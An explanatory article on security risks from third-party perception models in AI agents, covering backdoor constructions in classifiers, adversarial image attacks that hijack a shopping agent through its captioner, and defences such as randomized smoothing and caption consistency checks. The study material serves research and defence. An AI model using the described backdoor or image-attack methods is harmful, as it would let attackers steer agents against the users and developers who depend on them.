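# Risks from third-party perception models in AI agents

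## Perception models that agents take from others

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or calling another program, and then chooses again after the result comes back. The language model cannot use a photograph or a recording directly. Perception models convert images, sound or raw text into a form that the decision-making part of the agent can use, such as a caption, a transcript, a label, a pair of screen coordinates or a list of numbers. The agent developer, meaning the person or firm that builds the agent and is responsible for what it does, often gets these models from a supplier, meaning whoever trained, altered, hosts or distributes them. The developer also inherits any flaws in the models, usually without being told what they are.

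For example, a customer tells a shopping agent, "Buy the least expensive red blanket." A speech recogniser turns the recording into text, the agent opens a shop's website, and a captioner describes each product photograph in a line of text. The language model compares these descriptions and the prices with the order, then picks and buys a blanket. The agent's developer downloaded the captioner and rents the speech recogniser, but trained neither. The photographs come from sellers the developer has never met.

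The visual half of this agent follows a real research design. In *VisualWebArena*, Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024) wrote 910 web tasks, including the red blanket task, and ran a captioning model over every image on a page before passing the page's text to a language model. On the shopping tasks, captions raised GPT-4's success rate from 9.23% to 16.74%. Language models have improved a great deal since, so these figures mainly explain why developers added captioners. The team chose BLIP-2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), because it did slightly better than the alternative, was smaller and needed less graphics memory. Their reasons did not include how the captioner behaves when somebody tries to make it fail. A research prototype didn't need that, but a developer who copies the design into a product gets a captioner that wasn't chosen to withstand attacks.

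### From pixels and sound to a click

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) represents an agent as a graph of components. An arrow from the captioner to the language model means that the captioner's output becomes part of the language model's input. Where the language model receives only text, as in the shopping agent, the caption is its only information about the photograph. If the captioner writes "red blanket" for a photograph of a grey blanket, no later component has the information needed to correct the error.

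Voice agents also rely on outside perception models. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce tutorial, shows how to build a hospital receptionist that can book and cancel appointments. Silero, a two-megabyte model, detects when the caller has stopped speaking. Deepgram's hosted speech recogniser returns provisional transcripts and then a final one, and only the final transcript goes to the language model. Before the agent cancels an appointment, two outside models have therefore determined when the caller finished and which words the caller used.

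The tutorial's claim that all production voice agents use such a chain is too broad. A later paper, *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026), describes the chain as typical of earlier systems and reports a move towards models that process speech directly. But merging the parts may change less than it appears to. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two speech language models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, with explicit chains built on the same language models, and concluded that they behave like a recogniser feeding a language model. Ultravox was almost indistinguishable from its chain. Two models are a small sample, but the results suggest that merged models still do speech recognition internally rather than in a separate component.

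Agents that operate ordinary software need to know what is on the screen and where. A screen parser supplies the inventory. OmniParser, which Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, built at Microsoft, is itself an assembly:

- a detector finds the icons and buttons in a screenshot;
- a text recogniser, the kind of model that turns letters in an image into characters, finds the written labels;
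- a version of BLIP-2, which the team trained further on 7,000 icon descriptions, writes what each icon does.

The parser numbers the resulting boxes, and the language model answers with the number of the box it picks. In a test of 112 small tasks, GPT-4V picked the right box 93.8% of the time with the labels and descriptions, up from 70.5% without them. Other designs also use ready-made components, and *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) lists text recognisers and several object detectors among them.

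A grounding model does the narrower job of turning a language model's instruction, such as "click the Buy button", into the button's coordinates. Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, trained one called UGround. On a standard test, it found the right element in 73.3% of cases, compared with 18.3% for GPT-4o alone. They also note that a single grounding error can leave an agent stuck and make the whole task fail. Grounding models also help agents complete whole tasks. In *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025), GPT-4o alone completed 5.0% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work, and 27.0% when a separate grounding model chose where to click and the agent had up to 100 steps. Both comparisons use GPT-4o, which is now old, but researchers still build separate grounding models. Tian, Dong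 and colleagues (2026), in *PixelOne*, report one that averages 83.8% over four tests and takes 0.43 seconds per click.

The last two kinds of component are embedding models and content classifiers. An embedding model turns an input into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar vectors. CLIP, the best-known family, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) explains that the two encoders learn together by matching pictures to their captions. A shopping agent could use an embedding model to find products that resemble a customer's photograph. A content classifier assigns a label, such as "counterfeit" or "contains instructions aimed at the agent", and the developer's code then allows or blocks the item based on that label.

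### Three forms of supply

An agent can use either a hosted model or a downloaded one for the same perception task. *GUI-360°* (2025), a benchmark for computer-using agents, tests OpenAI's hosted models, the downloadable Qwen2.5-VL-7B and OmniParser as screen parsers. In speech, the receptionist above uses Deepgram, a rented service, while the comparison system in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) runs Whisper large-v3, an open-weight recogniser. The two options may be similarly accurate, but they differ in what the provider and the agent's operator each hold.

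| Form of supply | What the agent developer holds | What the supplier can change | What an attacker can study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | An account, the documentation, and a record of its own inputs and outputs | The whole model, at any time, behind the same address | Outputs, by sending inputs like any other customer |
| Downloaded weights | A complete copy of the model | Nothing in that copy, only what later downloads contain | Everything, on the attacker's own machines |
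| Encoder inside a multimodal model | Whatever the seller of the whole model provides: full weights, or only an account | The encoder together with the rest, whenever the seller issues a new version | The encoder's public ancestor, if it has one, even where the finished model is closed |

The encoder inside a multimodal model is the easiest perception model to overlook. If the developer of the shopping agent drops the captioner and buys a multimodal model that accepts photographs directly, the agent still relies on a perception model, because a vision encoder inside the multimodal model turns each photograph into vectors for the language model. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that this encoder determines which visual information reaches the language model.

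In one study, researchers built 210 multimodal models from 70 encoders and three language models, keeping the encoders frozen while training the rest. A model built this way contains the original encoder unchanged, including any weaknesses. Other developers retrain the encoder too. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team started from the official checkpoints of SigLIP-2, a Google encoder, and then trained the encoder and language model together on about two trillion tokens. Developers would have to test the retrained model to find out how much of the original weakness remains.

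Many vision-language models rely on one of a few image encoders. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that encoders trained with CLIP's objective are the most common choice and that many later models use SigLIP, a variant of CLIP. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 also has a SigLIP-style encoder, though InternVL3.5 uses one from its own family. Gou and colleagues built the first version of UGround on LLaVA-NeXT, an open multimodal model, with CLIP as its image encoder. A developer who downloads that version for an agent therefore also depends on LLaVA-NeXT and CLIP. A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, would record these dependencies, but without one the developer has to find them in the paper.

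### Four sources of trouble

An unintended weakness is a flaw that nobody introduced on purpose. The captioner may be poor at telling maroon from red, or the recogniser may mistranscribe accented speech. Such errors turn up by chance, but people can also search for them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misread it. For an image *x* and a model *f*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) is the output the attacker wants, while no pixel value changes by more than a small bound *ε* (‖*δ*‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ *ε*). Wu and colleagues set *ε* at 16/256, a sixteenth of the full range of a pixel's value and a common standard for changes that people do not notice. They assume the attacker is a seller on the platform who can alter only their own product's picture and text.

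A backdoor is a behaviour that somebody has planted in a model. The altered model gives the same outputs as a clean one on ordinary inputs, but when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, it gives the output the attacker chose. In the shopping agent, the trigger might be a small emblem in the corner of a photograph, and the planted behaviour might be to caption whatever is in the picture as a red blanket. The attacker could be the supplier, one of its employees, someone who got examples into the training data, or a third party who trained the model further and passed it on. Ordinary accuracy tests do little to reveal the backdoor, because the test photographs lack the emblem and the backdoored captioner scores as well on them as the clean one.

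Tampering in delivery occurs when a supplier trains a sound model but the developer receives a different one. Somebody may replace the file on a download site, or publish an altered copy under a name that differs by a hyphen. The alteration may well be a backdoor, so the model's behaviour can look identical to the previous case, but the remedy differs. If the supplier has published a checksum (a short number computed from the file), the developer can detect the change by comparing it with the checksum of the downloaded file. This comparison can't detect a backdoor that was already in the supplier's file, because the checksums match.

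A silent update can create risks even if no one has bad intentions. For example, the supplier of a hosted speech recogniser might replace its model with a better one without telling customers. Average accuracy rises, but the recogniser now writes "fifty" for some speakers who say "fifteen". The developer tested only the old model, which is no longer in use.

In *SoK*, an overview of agent supply chains, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish conventional software, whose dependencies are settled before release, when the developer can still inspect them, from agents, which pick up many of their dependencies while running. They are concerned with retrieved documents and tools rather than perception models, but the distinction applies to perception models too. Downloaded weights can be inspected before release, whereas each call to a hosted model uses whatever version the supplier is serving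 at that moment. The supplier cannot change a downloaded copy without the developer's knowledge, but it will not repair that copy either.

### Who can know of a flaw

Suppliers know what they trained on and what they found in their own tests, and a supplier that planted a backdoor knows its trigger. The agent developer knows, as the supplier does not, how much harm a wrong caption can do once an agent acts on it. An unintended weakness may be unknown to everyone until someone looks for it, and then it matters a good deal who looked and what access they had.

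An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can also inspect the weights and code. White-box access makes adversarial examples far easier to find, because the attacker can compute how each pixel influences the output instead of guessing. Perception models are more exposed to white-box attacks than the language models that use their output. Wu and colleagues, who attacked a captioner like the shopping agent's, point out that components that process inputs often run on the user's side and so are likely to be open-weight, even when the language model is a closed service.

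The developer who downloaded the captioner has the same access to it as the attacker, but the attacker can easily end up knowing more about it. The developer has a whole agent to build and would need assurance about every photograph a seller might upload, while the attacker needs only one photograph that works. The attacker can also experiment on a private copy for months without leaving a trace in anyone's logs, and can reuse the result against every agent that contains the same captioner.

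Attackers sometimes have more access to a model than the developers who use it. Qwen3-Omni, a speech model that Qiu and colleagues tried, is available both as downloadable weights and as a hosted service, but at the time only the service could answer aloud fast enough for conversation. A developer who uses the service has only black-box access to a model whose weights an attacker may be able to download and inspect, at least as far as the hosted version matches the released one.

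Keeping a model closed does not keep attackers out either, because an adversarial example made on one model sometimes works on another, an effect called transfer. Attackers without access to the target can develop their examples on public models, as Wu and colleagues did when they used four CLIP encoders against closed language models. Many public encoders are available. *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?* (2026) used six structurally different ones for a study of design software, all with public weights, from OpenAI, LAION, Google, Kakao Brain, Meta and Alibaba. A developer who bought a closed multimodal model may not know which of these, if any, its encoder descends from, but an attacker can try several without knowing this.

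When a perception model's weights are public, agent developers and researchers can search it for flaws, just as attackers can. A supplier that hosts its model can instead monitor queries and close accounts that seem to be looking for flaws. Which advantage matters more depends on whether defenders search the public weights and whether such a search can find the flaws.

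## What theory says about checking a model trained by someone else

The simplest way to look for flaws in a model is to run it on many inputs and count the mistakes. Suppose the developer of the shopping agent draws 3,000 photographs at random from those that sellers upload, checks every caption by hand and finds no errors. If the captioner's true error rate is *p*, the probability of finding no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 3,000 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

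Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note addressed mainly to surgeons, traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and warns against treating a run of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe. Likewise, an agent that reads 100,000 photographs a month could misread 100 of them and still be consistent with the clean test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, add that the upper bound can mislead when people use it in further calculations. A developer who multiplies 0.1% by the cost of a wrong purchase is treating a pessimistic limit as the expected rate.

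The bound only covers photographs sampled the same way as the test photographs. An attacker can choose a photograph that random sampling would almost never produce. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that uses a simple checksum. The attacker splits the values of an input into *n* groups and fixes a secret string of *n* bits. The altered network checks whether the signs of the values in each group match the corresponding secret bit, and gives the attacker's chosen answer if every group matches. An unprepared input passes with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, but the attacker can make any input pass by changing at most one value in each group, plus one more to select the answer.

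With *n* = 40, an ordinary photograph has about one chance in a trillion of setting off the backdoor, and the attacker needs to change 41 values. To establish with 95% confidence that the chance is that low, the developer would need to run more than three trillion tests that don't set it off.

### What "undetectable" means

Anyone who reads the network's code can find and use the checksum backdoor, so Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with cryptography. They first define what it means for a backdoor to be undetectable.

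They compare two training procedures. The honest one returns a classifier *h*. The dishonest one returns a classifier *h̃* together with a secret key, and whoever holds the key can turn any input *x* into a nearby input *x*′ for which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm *A* can tell which procedure produced the classifier:

|Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1]| ≤ negl(*n*)

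Here *n* is a security parameter, much like the length of a key. "Efficient" means the running time of *A* grows no faster than some power of *n*. The right-hand side is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any power of *n*. For a large enough *n*, an auditor running *A* does hardly better than a coin toss.

The definition has a black-box version, which fits a developer who rents a hosted model, and a white-box version, which fits one who downloads the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the auditor in the white-box version receives the training data as well as every weight. The white-box guarantee is stronger because this auditor can also run every black-box test.

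### The black-box result

A digital signature scheme gives its owner a private key for signing messages and a public key that anybody can use to check a signature. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature in a feasible amount of time. A dishonest supplier can build the public key and the checking procedure into a classifier, which then treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature:

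*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *s*) = (−1)<sup>*y*</sup> if *s* is a valid signature of (*w*, *y*), and *h*(*w*, *y*, *s*) otherwise

Most of the input is *w*, the single bit *y* selects the answer, and *s* holds the signature. The supplier signs with the private key, so they change at most the signature bits and one other bit. For everyone else, the classifier agrees with the honest one on every input they try. To find an input on which the two differ, a tester would have to forge a signature.

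The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already depends on that assumption. The result holds for classifiers of any architecture, so no amount of querying can rule out such a backdoor in a hosted model. Observing attacks doesn't help much either, because a shop that catches ten doctored photographs still cannot make an eleventh. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

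A developer with the weights is in a better position, because the checking procedure is in the network and the construction does not disguise it. The developer might recognise it, but still could not find an input that sets it off. Training the model a little further may not remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network as one of similar size, with one more layer, that computes the same function and that gradient descent (the standard training method) leaves unchanged. However, an attentive developer should be suspicious of a network that training cannot change.

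*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version of the attack for image classification, though checking signatures took considerable computing. In a hosted service, that computing would happen on the supplier's machines, where the customer could not see it.

### The white-box result

The white-box construction hides the backdoor in random numbers. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer:

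*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> cos(2π(⟨*g*<sub>*i*</sub>, *x*⟩ + *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)) )

An honest supplier draws the hidden weights *g*<sub>*i*</sub> from a normal distribution and the offsets *b*<sub>*i*</sub> at random, leaves both fixed, and trains only the output weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. A dishonest supplier draws the hidden layer from a different distribution, with a regularity along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input flips the sign of every cosine, so the sum changes sign and the answer flips.

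To tell the two distributions apart, an auditor would have to solve continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers already rely on the difficulty of lattice problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Its security depends on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

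In both constructions the supplier tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A client could therefore specify the training data and the algorithm, demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran that algorithm, and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the proof would also have to cover the random numbers, or the client would have to supply them. Such proofs take the supplier far more work than the training itself. They also require the client to know how the model should be trained, and a developer who downloads a captioner usually depends on the supplier for that knowledge.

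The key to the white-box backdoor is a vector that the attacker adds to the input, so anyone who obtains a photograph both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key and reuse it. More seriously, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the construction based on learning with errors, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. The backdoor therefore gives its owner little advantage over other attackers, even though it is well hidden.

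### Which networks the proofs cover

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. That is a fair summary of their results for hosted models, but their white-box constructions, which apply to downloaded weights, cover only networks with one hidden layer of random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that a known random distribution of clean weights gives researchers a definite baseline for defining detection, and that with a single hidden layer they don't have to work out how a hidden signal travels through later layers. CLIP's image encoders, BLIP-2 and Whisper have many layers and trained weights, so the 2022 white-box proofs don't cover them.

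Kalavasis and colleagues later extended the white-box guarantee to a class of neural networks and language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that its code no longer reveals how it works. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the technique remains far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor in this construction have to contain obfuscated circuits. A developer who found such a circuit in an ordinary captioner would have good reason to ask about it.

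Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem covers deep networks, under three conditions:

- the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input values into a smaller number *m*;
- the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances beyond set limits;
- the inputs are whole numbers within a bounded range, as pixel values are.

The supplier generates the matrix together with a secret vector *z*, chosen so that the network gives *x* and *x* + *z* almost the same output for every *x*. A large change to the input barely affects the output, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. In an embedding model, two visibly different pictures would receive nearly the same vector. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network placed an ankle boot and its backdoored version closer together than it placed two ordinary pictures from the same category.

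Their guarantee is called statistical because it holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. The auditor's advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This limit is roughly 0.1 if the first layer compresses a hundredfold, so the backdoor is well hidden only under heavy compression. The supplier could also use the secret vector legitimately, by revealing it to prove that it trained the model. This theorem does not cover standard image encoders either, because they learn their first layer instead of fixing it at random.

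Two other papers from 2026 study image classifiers closer to those in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* applies the sparse-component approach to pre-trained networks with many layers, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* places the backdoor in a classifier's internal representations. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the first as a result against computationally limited auditors, under assumptions different from their own. According to them, the second reports that its backdoors survived several defences applied after training. This evidence is experimental, so a better detector could still find the backdoors.

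These results show that a detector's clean result is not general proof that a model has no backdoor. They do not show that the backdoors attackers actually plant would escape the practical detectors tested in later experiments.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender may not need to find a backdoor to remove it. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

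The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program does modular addition and subtraction, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, a user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it again to add the two results. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so the whole attempt fails at most about 45% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right. The user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

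In machine learning, the simplest case is when the correct output is a linear function of the input. The attacker has chosen an input *x*\* on which the model misbehaves. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with *x*\*, so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the input space. The model is accurate on most of that space, so its outputs at both points are probably correct, and extending the line through them gives the output at *x*\*. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The attacker's tampering at *x*\* has no effect because the defender never queries the model there. The method needs no labelled data or access to the weights, and the number of queries does not depend on how many values an input has.

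Goldwasser and colleagues mainly restrict the task. The model only needs good average accuracy, which the defender can check by ordinary testing. The correct answers, however, must be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a Boolean function made up of a few strong components, such as a shallow decision tree, and the inputs must be spread uniformly over the whole input space. Photographs are not distributed this way. A picture drawn uniformly from all possible 224×224 images looks like television static, and no captioner can be accurate on static because it has no correct caption.

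These methods also amplify the model's errors. With the basic linear method, getting an answer within δ of the correct one at the attacker's chosen input requires a model that is accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs, where *n* is the number of values in each input. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the model's error on most images would have to be about three million times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the answer. An improved method reduces the growth in error from order *n* to order *n*<sup>0.9</sup>, provided that any noise in the true labels is harmless. For polynomials of degree *d*, the growth is exponential in *d*.

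A method that worked for every task would give the defender no advantage over collecting fresh examples and training a new model, because when the correct answers follow no pattern, each query reveals only the answer to that query. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for defenders who can only query the model, and they cite a similar 2024 conclusion by Christiano and colleagues for defenders who hold the weights. A method can therefore be useful only if it is limited to certain tasks. Nobody has shown that captioning or speech recognition is among them, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their own evidence preliminary.

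### Randomized smoothing

A more practical guarantee is possible against adversarial examples. Many proposed defences held up against known attacks and then failed against stronger ones. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) instead offers a separate proof for each input. The method turns any classifier *f* into a new classifier, *g*. To classify an input, *g* makes many copies of it, adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs *f* on the noisy copies and returns the most frequent label.

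Suppose *f* gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability *p*, which is more than one half. Then *g* returns that same label for every input within a distance

*R* = σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

of the original. Distance here means ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, so Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28. This is the two-class form. With more classes, *R* is half of σ times the difference between Φ<sup>−1</sup> of the winner's probability and Φ<sup>−1</sup> of the runner-up's.

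The proof works by finding the worst classifier consistent with the vote. An attacker who shifts the input by δ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the winning label a share *p* of the original cloud, the one that loses most from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the winner's share falls to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*). Since this is the worst case, the guarantee holds however *f* works. The vote alone can't support a larger radius, so the guarantee is also tight.

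If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. Changing every value of a 224×224 colour image by 8/255 is hard to see, but the change has a length of 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2, which is 38 times the certified radius. The limit that Wu and colleagues set in their attacks on agents, 16/256, allows a length of about 24. A change of length 0.32, spread evenly over the whole image, alters each value by about a fifth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

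The certificate does not show whether the larger change would fool the classifier. It is more useful against concentrated changes. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 brightness steps in one pixel, or of 25 steps in each of 100 pixels.

More noise extends the radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. With *p* still at 0.9, certifying a length of 12.2 would take noise with a standard deviation more than nine times the full brightness range, which would leave nothing of the photograph visible. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, and for 12% at a radius of 3.0. The larger radius required a classifier that used more noise, and its ordinary accuracy was 44% instead of 67%.

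Voting also takes many queries, because nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a neural network and the defender has to estimate it from a sample. By the rule of three, if 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 95% confident that *p* is at least 0.97, which gives a radius of 0.47 when σ = 0.25. A unanimous vote of 1,000 copies gives a radius of 0.69, and one of 100,000 gives 1.0. Reaching 12.2 at the same noise level would take more than 10<sup>500</sup> queries.

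### Smoothing a model that someone else trained

Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. A developer who rents a classifier can't retrain it this way, and an ordinary classifier is inaccurate on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) place a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of the unchanged classifier. The developer makes noisy copies of an image, runs each through the denoiser and then the classifier, and counts how many copies receive each label. The proof still holds, with the denoiser and classifier together as *f*.

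The team trained some denoisers to restore the original image, and refined others so that the classifier would give the denoised image the same label it had given the original. The second method needs the classifier's weights. When the team assumed they didn't have those weights, they trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers and relied on it transferring to the target, as attacks can. The table gives their results for ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet.

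| Method | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 | Certified at radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing alone, classifier unchanged | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Denoiser trained without the classifier's weights | 31% | 12% | 4% |
| Denoiser trained with the classifier's weights | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| Classifier itself trained on noise | 52% | 39% | 29% |

The bottom row is their figure for Cohen and colleagues' method, slightly above the 49% in the original paper. Access to the weights adds only about two percentage points, which is encouraging for customers of hosted services. Retraining the classifier adds far more. The protection also lowers ordinary accuracy. The version behind the 31% figure labelled 56% of images correctly, and the one behind the 12% figure labelled only 34% correctly.

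Salman and colleagues also wrapped the image classification services of Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without access to any of their weights. The number of calls is the obstacle for a developer, because a vote over 1,000 noisy copies turns one paid request into 1,000, and an agent has to wait for all of them before it can act. The method also needs a fixed list of labels to count votes. The shopping agent's captioner might return "a red blanket", "a folded red throw" and "red fabric on a bed" for three noisy copies of one photograph. The developer would have to sort such captions into categories before counting votes, and the certificate would cover only the category.

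Later work, called diffusion-denoised smoothing, improved the denoiser by using a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which has already learned to remove noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that denoising in several steps is slower and lets errors build up, so the cleaned image can differ substantially from the original. The classifier then receives images unlike those it was trained on, and the paper aims to make the classifier more robust to that difference.

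All these certificates remain valid when the supplier is malicious, because the proof assumes nothing about *f*. But they establish only that the label stays the same within the radius, and that label may be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) note that a supplier can corrupt the model's answers for every input near a chosen one without noticeably lowering average accuracy. The model then gives the supplier's answer on every noisy copy, so that answer wins the vote.

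Smoothing can still neutralise a backdoor if its trigger is small compared with the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues showed this in 2022 for tasks in which the correct answer changes gradually with the input. A supplier who knows the noise level can respond with a larger trigger, or use error-correcting codes so that the signature survives the noise. Sellers who doctor their own photographs have no such control over the captioner, so smoothing protects a developer better against them than against the supplier.

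## Experiments on unintended weaknesses in perception components

Wu and colleagues tested how a seller could manipulate a whole agent by altering only one product photograph, which takes up less than 5% of the pixels on the page. They wrote 200 tasks for VisualWebArena's three websites (a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum). Each task combines a user's ordinary request with a conflicting goal of the attacker's, and a script checks at the end whether the attacker achieved it. Some goals are to mislead the agent about a product, such as its colour, price or seller's email address. Others are to make the agent take an action, such as putting the item in the basket or leaving a comment.

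The team kept only tasks that a good agent could complete without interference, and started every run on the page with the doctored picture. Otherwise an attack might have failed just because the agent never saw the picture. A real seller would also have to get the agent to view the listing, so the success rate across all shopping trips would be lower than the rates below.

### How a captioner helped the attacker

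The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the attacker reaches their stated goal. For agents built on GPT-4o, it depended heavily on where the captions came from.

| Source of the captions | Captions carrying the attacker's message | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight captioner, attacked directly | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o captions each picture itself | 38% | 19% |
| No captions, only the screenshot | – | 10% |

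In the last two rows, the attacker had no access to the model that read the picture and relied on transfer from public CLIP encoders. When the attacker could instead add written instructions for the agent to the listing, the rate was 40%. An open-weight captioner therefore makes a doctored picture almost as effective as planted text, and a human moderator is much less likely to notice the picture.

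To find out where an attack gets through, Wu and colleagues put a number on each arrow in their graph of the agent. Suppose the arrow *e* carries an output *c*, such as a caption. They define AdvIn(*c*) as the highest attack success rate that *c* could lead to if the attacker tampered with nothing further along. The weight of the arrow is the average of this over the outputs it carries:

λ(*e*) = E[AdvIn(*c*)]

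In their tests, AdvIn(*c*) is either 1 or 0. A caption scores 1 if a language model that followed it perfectly would do what the attacker wants. If 80% of captions score 1 and the language model follows half of those, the arrow into the language model has a weight of 0.8 and the arrow out of it has a weight of 0.4. A component that lowers the weight blocks part of the attack.

The captioner blocked almost nothing (its outgoing arrow had a weight of 0.92), but GPT-4o then stopped about two-thirds of what reached it. The older GPT-4V did much worse, and the attacker succeeded in 67% of runs. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give lower priority to instructions from untrusted inputs.

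The captioner made the agent easier to attack for much the same reasons that it made the agent better at shopping. It processes each photograph separately and at a useful size, whereas a screenshot shows the photograph as one small patch among many. It also turns the photograph into a plain statement, which the language model can use without interpreting pixels. In a simulated experiment, the transferred attack worked 29% of the time on a small picture in a large screenshot, and 55% of the time when the picture filled much more of the screen. Adding text that described the original picture lowered these rates to 13% and 38%. A captioner removes both obstacles to the attack, the small size and the accurate description, and because its weights are public, the attacker doesn't need transfer.

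Adding parts that check the agent's work can also make attacks more successful if those parts receive doctored captions. One design includes an evaluator, which reviews a finished attempt and can order another. With clean captions, the evaluator cut the attacker's success rate from 31% to 25%, but when it also received the doctored captions, the rate rose to 36%. With a value function, which scores possible actions before the agent chooses one, the rate was 26% with clean captions and 38% with doctored ones. A developer who connects one captioner to every part of the agent gets the higher attack success rate in both cases.

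### Defending the captioned agent

Wu and colleagues first told GPT-4o to trust the picture when picture and text disagreed, and then told it to stop if it saw a disagreement. Neither instruction helped. Having GPT-4o paraphrase untrusted text before using it lowered the attacker's success rate only from 31% to 27.5%.

A consistency check worked much better. The agent sent each image on the page to the language model separately, asked for a new caption, and replaced the old one if the two conflicted. This cut the success rate of the captioner attack to nearly zero. The drawback is that the agent has to make a separate call and wait for a caption for every image, and 70% of the web pages in the test had more than ten images.

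An attacker who knows about the check can also target the model that performs it. That model is the same GPT-4o captioner as in the second row of the table, where 38% of captions carried the attacker's message. Since λ is an upper limit on the attacker's overall success, that success cannot exceed 38% with the transferred attack the team used. This limit is higher than the 31% measured for the agent without any defence, so it doesn't prove that the check helps against such an attacker. The check probably would help, given the 19% measured for the agent that captioned its own pictures.

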